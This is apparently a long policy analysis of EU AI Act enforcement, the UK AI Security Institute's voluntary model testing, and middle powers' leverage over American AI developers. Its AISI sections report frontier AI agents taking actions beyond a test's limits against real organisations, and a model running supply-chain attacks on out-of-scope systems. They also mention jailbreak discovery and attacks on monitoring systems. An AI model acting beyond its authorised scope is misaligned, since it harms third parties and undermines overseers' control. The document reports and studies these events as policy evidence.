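| Meta | Refused to sign |

xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties took effect, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. Meta had already said that it would stay out. It was still the most notable company to have declined in January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article, which adds that the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either. The decision is always open to revision, because the Commission accepts signatures at any time.

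A company that refuses the Code must still meet all its duties under the Act. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta has to do this for every duty that applies to it, and xAI for documentation and copyright. Each must explain its own method, whereas a signatory could point to one the Commission has already approved.

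Signing the Code may also reduce a company's fine, since the Commission must take its commitments under the Code into account when setting one. That gives developers a moderate incentive to sign. A company with many lawyers may still prefer to defend its own approach, especially if it expects the Commission to be cautious about enforcement. Meta's refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence that it breaks the law, and OpenAI's signature is weak evidence that it does more than it otherwise would.

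### From a request for information to a ban

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had enforcement powers that range from asking questions to restricting a model's sale. Providers have until 2 August 2027, however, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

A case can begin with the Commission's own monitoring, an alert from the scientific panel or a complaint. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how companies that build systems on someone else's model can complain if they think its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. These companies may notice missing or misleading information before officials do, but they may hesitate to report a developer they depend on.

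The European Commission's first formal step is a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask for documentation the developer should already have, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which can settle a misunderstanding with little effort but can also delay a case.

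If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows it to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, even when the developer has answered every question. The AI Office must consult the AI Board first but does not need its approval. It can use independent experts and demand access through an API, which lets software communicate with the model, or through other technical means, including source code. This is a considerable power for a body without a frontier developer on its territory, and Britain's AISI lacks it. However, none of Articles 91 to 93 allows officials to enter a developer's offices or data centres. If the company refuses access, the Commission can only fine it or restrict the model on the EU market.

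The European Commission's *Article 93* lists the measures that the Commission can demand next:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the representative
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the most important safety duties. The Commission can probably still fine a developer for a careless risk assessment, because its power to fine covers any relevant provision of the Act. But its clearest route to ordering new safeguards is to evaluate the model and find a serious risk. The Commission's legal power to order safeguards may therefore depend on how well the AI Office can test models.

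The power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such condition, only the general requirement that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The effect of a withdrawal depends on how the company distributes the model. If customers use it over the internet, the company can switch off access in the EU within hours. If they have downloaded the weights, the company can stop offering new copies but cannot retrieve the old ones.

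If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This may be the most likely way for the EU to change a model, because the developer chooses a remedy it finds acceptable and the Commission avoids a long legal dispute.

### What a fine would cost

Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, tell it the preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The fine must be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

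The table compares the maximum with the sales a company would lose by leaving a European market that accounts for an assumed 20% of its turnover.

| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Yearly sales lost by leaving the EU |
|---|---|---|
| €0.3 billion | €15 million | €60 million |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €1 billion |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €10 billion |

Exclusion would cost the largest company nearly seven times as much in sales as the maximum fine. The gap in profit would be smaller, because the company would also stop paying to serve Europeans. If its profit were 15% of its European sales, it would lose €1.5 billion in the first year, equal to the maximum fine. But the loss would recur every year, and the company would also lose customers it might have gained as the market grew, while a fine punishes a past infringement and leaves the company in business.

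Rapid growth weakens the fine further. If the company's turnover had doubled from €25 billion to €50 billion in a year, the maximum fine would be based on the lower figure and come to €750 million, or 1.5% of current turnover.

A fine of €1.5 billion is still large enough to affect whether a developer complies. The training rule in the earlier illustration cost €0.4 billion to follow everywhere, so ignoring it would pay only if the company put the chance of the maximum fine below about 27%. Most documentation duties must cost far less than that, so even a modest risk of a fine should be enough to make developers comply. But if a rule would delay a major release by several months, a developer might earn more from launching early than it could lose in fines. Only the threat of exclusion would then give it a financial reason to wait.

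### Models that never reach the European market

All these duties begin when a model is released in the EU, but some of the risks arise earlier. A developer may spend months using a new model to write its own software or help build the next model. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could act against its instructions on the company's systems. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by a professional association for privacy specialists, points out that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

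The Commission reads the exception for internal use narrowly. In its 2024 question-and-answer document, it relies on Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which exempts some purely internal uses of models, but not of models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act also covers models that a company uses for internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect the rights of people in the EU.

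On this reading, a model that runs the safety filter for a European chatbot would be covered even if no customer used it directly. A model that helps engineers in San Francisco design its successor is a harder case. The Commission could argue that the work is essential to a future product, and the developer could reply that Article 2 excludes this kind of research and development. The developer's argument seems stronger, because recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

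A model offered only to partners outside the EU is more clearly beyond the rules, because the developer has supplied it commercially but not on the EU market. The question began to matter in practice in 2026, with the dispute over which foreign authorities could see Anthropic's model Mythos. The rules would probably cover a model supplied commercially to even a few European banks, since the Act sets no minimum number of customers.

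A developer can therefore avoid the duties on its most dangerous model by keeping it off the EU market and selling a weaker one there. Europeans lose access to the stronger model but still face some of its risks, since someone in another country can use it to plan a cyberattack on a hospital in Lyon. The duty to notify the Commission during training gives it early warning of models that a company intends to sell in Europe, but a company with no such plans can argue that it is not yet a provider under the Act and has nothing to report.

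## The view that expert testing before release achieves more than law

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so capable of finding security flaws that it gave access only to chosen organisations. The model was not on the European market, and European officials learned little about it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Politico got no answer on whether the EU's AI Office had access. Britain's AI Security Institute had no legal right to the model either, but it had already tested Mythos and published its assessment the following Monday.

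Supporters of the British approach infer from this that companies will generally share a model with an outside body that understands the technology, keeps secrets and gives something useful back. They also expect companies to act on what that body finds, because companies want to know about the faults too. The Mythos episode supports the claim about access, but the comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the British approach, because the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers in April and nothing prevents a regulator from hiring experts as good as AISI's.

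### What a developer gains from AISI

In 2023, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued for state testing partly because the quality of developers' own safety research follows no common standard. It also argued that only governments can test for some dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A company can check whether its model explains published biology, but a government laboratory may be better able to judge which details would matter most to someone building a weapon.

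AISI also has the staff to do this work. The Decoder reports that it has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, some of them recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The AI Office was also large, with more than 125 staff, but it had trouble hiring in autumn 2025, when important posts were empty and rigid pay scales put off candidates from industry. AISI can pay more than the usual government rates.

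AISI's discretion makes cooperation less risky for developers. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the tests, and it publishes only selected results, without trade secrets or sensitive security information. techUK (2024), a technology trade association, adds that AISI does not intend its evaluations to certify a model as "safe" or "unsafe". A developer that shares a model therefore does not risk having it publicly labelled unsafe, but customers and foreign governments also get no verdict they could act on.

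AISI's work also helps developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use.

### From Bletchley to regular access

AISI's access to models began with a political understanding. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several countries and the leading AI companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. The understanding did not specify when a company had to provide a model, in what form or for how long. In February 2024, AISI announced that it had begun testing models before release.

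Others soon questioned how much access it had. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI made more detailed promises. They would assess the risks of their models before releasing them, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text is weaker on outside testing, which companies should consider "as appropriate". Its examples of outside testers are independent evaluators, the companies' "home governments" and other bodies those governments think suitable, so an American company could keep this promise without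 ever showing a model to AISI.

Access nevertheless improved. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. AISI and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. In August 2025 Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had given to AISI only after the public release. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and it suffered no penalty. Google DeepMind signed a new research agreement with AISI that December, and in May 2026 Microsoft began working with AISI to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

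By The Decoder's count, AISI had tested at least 16 models by April 2026, but only three frontier models before their public launch. The true number may be higher, since AISI does not publish everything. If the count is roughly right, most of AISI's work by then was on models that people were already using. AISI can also lose access to models. The White House's request in September 2026 left it without new ones for 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

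### How a test runs

AISI first has to decide which models to test. In its early account of its methods, AISI suggested using training compute as a rough guide to capability, but acknowledged that this could miss some dangerous systems. It planned to test models before release and afterwards, when it can observe how they perform in ordinary use.

The developer decides how long the testers have. Outside evaluators of frontier models may get no time before release, less than a week, or more than 20 working days. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, repeat them and fix their errors. But the developer has to assign staff to help the testers, and a long evaluation can interfere with the model's launch date.

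The developer also controls which version the testers see. In July 2026, AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking requests. OpenAI says AISI disabled them to measure what the underlying model could do. A test with the filters on would show whether an ordinary criminal could get the same help. AISI needs both results, because either one alone would understate the danger of a capable model behind a weak filter.

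AISI measures capability in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. Its simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. Harder tests use a simulated company network and require a long series of steps. Other teams try to break a model's safeguards, examine whether it acts against its users' intentions, or attack the systems that companies use to monitor their models internally. AISI found that models solved harder tasks when it let them use more computing power during a test, so a model may get a reassuring score only because the testers set the limit too low.

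AISI gives its test results to the British government, to inform it about the risks, and to the developer, to help it improve its safeguards. It may later publish some of the results. If they are bad, AISI can warn the developer and ministers, but it cannot order a fix or stop the release.

### What the tests found in 2026

Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag exercises. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, taking over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network had no human defenders or security monitoring. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model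 as a step up in a field that was already improving fast.

AISI had trouble keeping its forecasts up to date. In November 2025 it estimated that models' abilities in this area were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, and that a later version of Mythos completed every attack simulation AISI had. A government could have learned from the companies' own announcements that the models were improving, but it could see how fast from AISI's series of comparable tests.

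In August AISI disclosed that one of its tests had gone wrong. It had given AI agents a simulated network to attack and a live internet connection, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in roughly a fifth of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Some of the actions were directed at real people and organisations. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

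The incident showed that models could exceed their instructions and attack real targets, but it is poor evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere. AISI had intended the agents to attack only the simulated network. According to OpenAI, nobody had told them explicitly how they could use the internet, and AISI thinks this may have contributed. The episode also weakened the argument that developers can safely leave testing to experts. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both found their models hacking real organisations in other safety tests that summer, so the problem was not unique to AISI.

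In a fully simulated test, AISI gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, again with the filters off, a hacking task with defined limits. It counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they depend on, against systems outside those limits. Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

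By contrast, OpenAI's report on Astra's safety describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, and cites a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Both findings could be correct if Astra respects limits in everyday programming but not when it is told to hack something. This is probably the best example of what an outside tester adds, because someone who read only OpenAI's figures would have expected the opposite of what AISI found. But AISI published its result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

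### What developers changed afterwards

There is good evidence that AISI's findings have led to stronger safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described their work with AISI. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* presents this work as voluntary collaboration to find weaknesses. OpenAI reported that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI said it had responded by fixing product settings, enforcing its policies differently and training its filters on the weaknesses. Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had discovered a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's protections across many kinds of request. Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards to deal with the underlying problem.

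These accounts come from the companies, which benefit from appearing cooperative, and outsiders cannot check how much the fixes achieved. Still, the companies named specific faults and repairs, and they had little reason to limit the repairs to Britain, since a filter with a known flaw is a risk to them everywhere. AISI may therefore have done more for users in other countries than a British law on documentation would have. However, the companies changed their filters and enforcement, and neither said it had retrained a model because of AISI.

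There is no comparable evidence that AISI has delayed or stopped a release. The summaries of its posts from February 2024 to October 2026 mention no such case. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, but attributed that decision to its own view of the risks. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), one developer said after the August incident that it looked forward to working with AISI while it conducted its own investigation. The concrete changes Axios describes were to AISI's testing: tighter control of internet access and live monitoring that should block malicious agents.

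A developer might have quietly postponed a launch after a bad test result without the public finding out, because AISI is discreet. That discretion also prevents outsiders from confirming the most ambitious claim for the British approach.

### Whether AISI should have legal powers

Critics object that voluntary testing is weakest when it is most needed, because a developer that expects an embarrassing result or is racing a competitor to launch can give AISI the model late or not at all, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has been highly effective but warn that it depends on goodwill that is no longer certain. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, said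 Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there, because developers were unlikely to offer it voluntarily.

Supporters of this view reply that compulsion would reduce trust and slow releases. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can less easily make engineers discuss a half-finished safeguard or suggest where to look for its weaknesses. If the testers could also punish the company, its lawyers would have reason to limit every exchange to what is legally required. A mandatory testing period would also delay each release, including releases that help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

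In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She concludes that Britain depends on foreign models and should be careful about adding friction. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so rules specific to the EU could account for only the gap of four percentage points between the two, and other differences between the markets may explain part of that gap.

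The objection about trust is more serious, although it applies mainly to a regulator that uses its powers routinely. Parliament could let AISI keep testing models by agreement and demand access only when a developer refuses. The bigger difficulty is that the developer could then withhold its model from Britain, whose economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's. A legal power would probably work well against a company that is late or careless, but less well against one prepared to leave the British market.

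If AISI lost early access, it could still test closed models once they were on sale, and it could test models with published weights without anyone's permission. In 2026 AISI found that two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Britain could learn from such tests which capabilities are becoming widely available, but the results would come too late for developers to fix a closed model before launch.

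### Where British legislation stands

Testing is still voluntary in Britain. The debate over legislation has centred on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was not written for frontier developers. According to ITPro, the bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

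AI entered the Bill late. On 12 October 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, promised amendments on "loss-of-control" risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled its amendment a week later, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow, so the details that matter most to developers would come after the Bill.

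Accounts of the new clause differ. Smith wrote just before the debate in the House of Lords that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and punish those that refuse. It could cover a foreign developer as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used the developer's model. Miller's *Cyber security*, written when the Bill was back in the House of Commons, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Any reporting of near misses would be voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with one.

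Even on Smith's reading, the power has a gap much like the one in the EU's AI Act. If a developer comes within scope only through British essential services, a model that none of those services uses would not be covered. On Miller's reading, the clause would not lead to any testing before release, because officials would start asking questions only after something had gone wrong.

Members of both houses proposed stronger measures:

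- Legal powers for AISI: Lord Tarassenko put forward three amendments on a statutory AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. This is the proposal closest to what critics of voluntary testing want.
- A single regulator: Lord Birt proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience with a wide remit, and the government rejected the idea of one regulator.
- Emergency shutdown: Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed letting ministers close data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* counted 11 MPs in support. The government later rejected a similar amendment by Lord Clement-Jones because blocking a model in Britain would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere, as TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports.
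- A ban on superintelligence: in September Sobel introduced a separate bill against AI systems able to override human authorities, which Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

Ministers have considered going further, and in early September were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, took up the subject late in the year, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from AISI, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* He has called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks, and developers would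 report incidents quickly. ITPro was still describing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as "upcoming" at the time.

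## The view that neither regulation nor testing gives much hold on American developers

Some observers think neither European law nor British testing will do much to influence American developers. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, has made this case at the greatest length. Leicht (2026), in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, addresses AI safety advocates, meaning the researchers, policy organisations and funders who worry mainly about catastrophic risks from very advanced AI. Many of them hope to use middle powers to change how companies in the United States and China develop models, a hope he calls "untenable in the world as it is today".

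### Why Leicht thinks outside pressure fails

Leicht starts from the premise that conditions on selling in a vital market amount to rules about development, and believers in the Brussels effect would agree. If he is right, the better the Brussels effect works, the more reason Washington has to resist it.

Leicht's next premise is that the EU will not enforce rules that become burdensome. He concedes that the usual complaints about the AI Act, such as its unpopularity and repeated delays, apply least to the rules on general-purpose models, and he calls the safety chapter of the Code of Practice a very effective tool for implementing them. But he argues that once a rule annoys a frontier developer, the company can get around it by using its economic weight and asking the US administration for help. That would leave only the transparency duties, and he doubts that they add enough to California's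 law on frontier models to justify the effort put into them.

The comparison with California slightly understates the strength of the EU's law, which covers more models and gives the AI Office stronger powers. But that advantage matters only if the Commission uses those powers, and Leicht wrote six months before it had them.

Leicht thinks treaties are even less promising. Campaigners have called on the UN to adopt "red lines" for AI, and some argue that governments could fall back on these once the public became alarmed. Leicht replies that the UN can do little about an issue if a major power objects, and that no US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have described what it would take to force an agreement, including middle powers threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht admires their honesty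 but thinks the plan shows that the goal is unachievable, because each country would gain a lot by defecting and none could back out safely.

Leicht also expects outside influence to weaken over time. Regulating foreign companies through a consumer market works best the first time, when officials can settle the details before politicians take much notice. The GDPR may have benefited from this, but AI is now a prominent political issue, and the US administration watches closely who regulates American technology companies. Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would encourage Europe to keep regulating them. His forecast is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on who is president, but it rests largely on one precedent.

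### What the attempt costs and what he would do instead

Leicht thinks that pursuing influence abroad also harms the advocates who pursue it. Opponents in the United States can dismiss a safety proposal as "European-style". Advocates also announced that they wanted to constrain America through foreign laws and treaties, which made it harder to reach agreements that might have quietly had the same effect.

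Advocates ask their own governments to use scarce leverage against Washington on something that benefits the whole world. Many have also hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models because they fear adding another competitor to the AI race. Leicht says that governments therefore take advocates less seriously on other subjects where their expertise would be useful. He gives few concrete cases, so it is hard to judge how much credibility they have lost.

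He wants safety advocates to work on how middle powers can cope with AI built by others. They could help governments prepare for cyberattacks and biological weapons, perhaps using money Europe is now spending on rearmament. They could also plan for an economy in which revenue moves from local workers to American companies that the government cannot easily tax. He wants them to help write national AI strategies even if this makes governments less interested in safety regulation. He leaves a "door back" to the original goal, since middle powers that became strong enough might influence development again.

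Better defences would reduce the harm from misuse, no matter who built the model. They would help less if a model escaped its developer's control, which many safety advocates consider the greater danger.

### McBride's doubts about testing

Britain's AISI has never forced a developer to do anything, so Leicht's argument about enforcement does not apply to it. But Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, thinks voluntary testing is in trouble too. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released its model Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes a LinkedIn post in which McBride called this "just the start of what is to come". He called any British AI strategy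 that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

According to TNW's account of his reasoning, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. AISI's expertise and discretion make it attractive to developers, but they would not solve this problem, because the objection comes from the developers' own government.

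Later that month, the White House asked for new models to be kept from AISI, which partly supported McBride's argument, although AISI regained access in October. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had described AISI as the only body outside the United States with early access to the Mythos models, and treated such access as a benefit to national security and growth. Early access can be valuable even if it is not guaranteed. McBride's argument is also about how long AISI's influence will last, and it does not change the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic repaired safeguards after AISI tested them.

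He also does not reject regulation altogether. A report he co-wrote, which the Tony Blair Institute summarised in *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (2026), advises governments to control a few critical systems, depend on foreign suppliers for frontier models, and "steer" other parts of the industry through regulation, procurement and standards.

### Chip-making equipment and memory

Proponents of this view want countries to bargain for access to AI by offering something that developers or the US government need. In an essay on bottlenecks, Leicht advises each country to find a sector outside AI that limits what AI can achieve in practice, become competitive in it, and use it to bargain early, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht (2025) adds that mutual dependency is a more reliable basis for an alliance than shared values.

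The Netherlands has the most obvious leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government stopped exports, factories could keep using the machines they had but would struggle to expand. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls such controls a "desperation move" that might not be in the interest of the Netherlands or the EU. ASML would lose sales, Europe would run short of the same chips, and Washington could retaliate over trade or defence.

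South Korea has a similar position in memory chips, which AI processors also need. But Leicht doubts that South Korea or Japan would reliably join a coalition against American wishes, because both depend on the United States for their security.

Such positions do not last forever. Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, says it is an open question which companies will hold positions like ASML's in the 2030s. It cites Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 as a warning that a country can lose control of a promising company before its value is clear.

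### Energy and data-centre sites

Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other input to AI, and that it could plausibly be the main bottleneck by 2030, even for the United States. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels, while Sweden, Finland and Canada have cool climates that make data centres cheaper to run.

In *Cut Off*, Leicht (2026) describes how a country could use data centres as leverage. It would offer an American company cheap electricity for a data centre in exchange for guaranteed access to the company's best models. If the company broke its promise, the country could cut off the power and leave the company's expensive chips idle. If the US government ordered the company to restrict access, American companies with money at stake abroad would angrily lobby against the order.

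The United Arab Emirates has already bargained successfully in this way. Leicht credits it with using its money and energy to get Washington to abandon restrictive rules on chip exports in 2025. Few countries are as well placed. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) notes that in Britain energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular. It advises the government to build enough capacity to run AI for critical uses and share any surplus with start-ups, universities and other middle powers.

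A host country has to subsidise the power or divert it from other users, and carrying out its threat could also cut off the data centre's local customers. Hosting the hardware does not guarantee access either. The American order of June 2026 covered any foreign person, so a data centre in Sweden would not have kept the two models available to Swedes. Such a deal gives a company a reason to lobby against an order like that, but the company would still have to obey it.

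### Purchase contracts and import rules

Any country with enough demand can bargain as a customer. Leicht (2026), in *Import Imperatives*, proposes government-backed agreements that would set out what a developer supplies to the state and the terms on which local companies can buy from it. He wants them to protect buyers against three risks:

- Rising prices: buyers should use software that lets them switch between models, so that no supplier can lock them in.
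- Reduced supply: a developer may move scarce computing power to its own training runs or to American customers, so a country should buy from several suppliers that run their models in different places.
- A complete cut-off: a country should keep secure data centres for national security work and have access to a weaker model from an ally, such as one by France's Mistral.

Public purchasing can also support suppliers at home. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that middle powers make binding, reciprocal commitments to buy, which would give suppliers dependable customers and revenue they could borrow against. But a government that cancels a contract with a frontier developer loses the service at once, and the developer may sell the capacity to someone else.

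Import rules are a more hostile option. A government can put extra burdens on foreign models, give tax advantages to domestic ones, or reserve public contracts for national companies. The EU has the most leverage because of the size of its market. Leicht acknowledges in *The Awareness Gap* that if much of the world adopted rules that slowed the spread of AI, developers would earn less abroad and investors would probably be less ambitious. But he presents this as a danger, and he thinks protection mainly hurts the country that imposes it. A business that has to use a weaker model may lose customers to foreign rivals with a better one. In his milder example, French civil servants struggle with a domestic video-call service, then give up and use the phone.

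### Forethought's plan to bargain with both great powers

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has published a more confrontational plan. Its author expects American companies to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and fears that the United States could then dominate its allies. Middle powers would first try to keep as much economic and military power as they could. They would host data centres, use American AI widely, buy shares in its developers and support American foreign policy in return for guaranteed access.

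If Washington still refused access, middle powers would turn to China. The plan acknowledges that this means threatening to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States, which is politically unthinkable at present. Later, middle powers might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access.

In the second stage, they would insist that superintelligence be built to refuse any order to crush other countries. The author acknowledges that this would work only if the United States could never retrain the system, replace it or switch it off. Other countries would find that almost impossible to verify.

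Threatening to supply China could end the military alliances that many of these countries depend on. The author also concedes that more independent powers could mean more war and a faster race to build dangerous technology. The earlier steps, such as hosting data centres and investing in developers, are much more practical and do not depend on the rest of the plan.

### An allied frontier model for $500 billion

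A country with its own frontier model would not need to bargain for one. Leicht generally advises against trying to build one, but the American order of June 2026 led him to work out what it would take. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years, though he claims only that his figures are of the right order of magnitude.

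| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to limit domestic opposition | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and repurposed computing power until the data centres are ready | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
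| Access to foreign AI agents, which do much of a developer's coding | 3 |

These items add up to $486 billion to $511 billion. The EU, Canada and Australia would be the most likely founders, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited to join. If all went well, the project might release a frontier model within about two years of its launch. Leicht told Reed (2026) in a podcast interview that every six months of delay would add roughly $100 billion.

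The project would depend on the United States for chips and, at first, for coding agents. Leicht expects Washington to exploit that dependence, and perhaps to retaliate through tariffs or by reducing intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine. He proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would withhold EUV machines, raw materials and possibly memory if the US blocked chip exports to the project. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the exports to continue. But if members used these assets as a shield, they would have little to bargain with elsewhere, and Washington could offer any one of them a better deal to leave.

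Leicht does not expect these countries to build a frontier model of their own, because finance ministries would have to borrow heavily for a speculative venture with no clear customers. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply by the blogger guywj, warns that his essay could become a case for doing nothing, since he dismisses anything less ambitious. Leicht argues that a model a few months behind the frontier would not be good enough if Washington withheld the best models, and would be unnecessary if it did not. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he adds that Washington would object if such a model were openly available, because it would undercut American companies. But in *Import Imperatives* he recommended a model like this as a fallback. It could keep hospitals and ministries running if access to American models were cut off, even if it could not compete commercially.

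*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is more hopeful about pooling resources. By its count, the United States has computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the other G7 countries together have the equivalent of 79,000. But its summary says that existing and planned capacity in Europe and elsewhere would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, although keeping up would probably take much more investment.

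### Whether access would make models safer

Almost all these deals would secure access to models, and a country could get everything it asked for without changing how a developer tests or trains them. It could also negotiate for safety, for example by requiring in a data centre contract that the developer give AISI each new model a month before release. Forethought suggests that middle powers press for a pause if the United States seems close to total dominance, and demand to see the specifications that govern how powerful AI behaves inside the US government.

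But every additional demand makes a deal harder to reach. Leicht thinks the coercion shield might work because the United States would only have to keep selling chips. Delaying a major release or retraining a model would be a much bigger burden on developers. He also objects in principle to countries using their leverage this way when they have more immediate interests to protect. His alternative therefore deals mainly with the risk of being cut off and would leave most decisions about safety with the developers and Washington.

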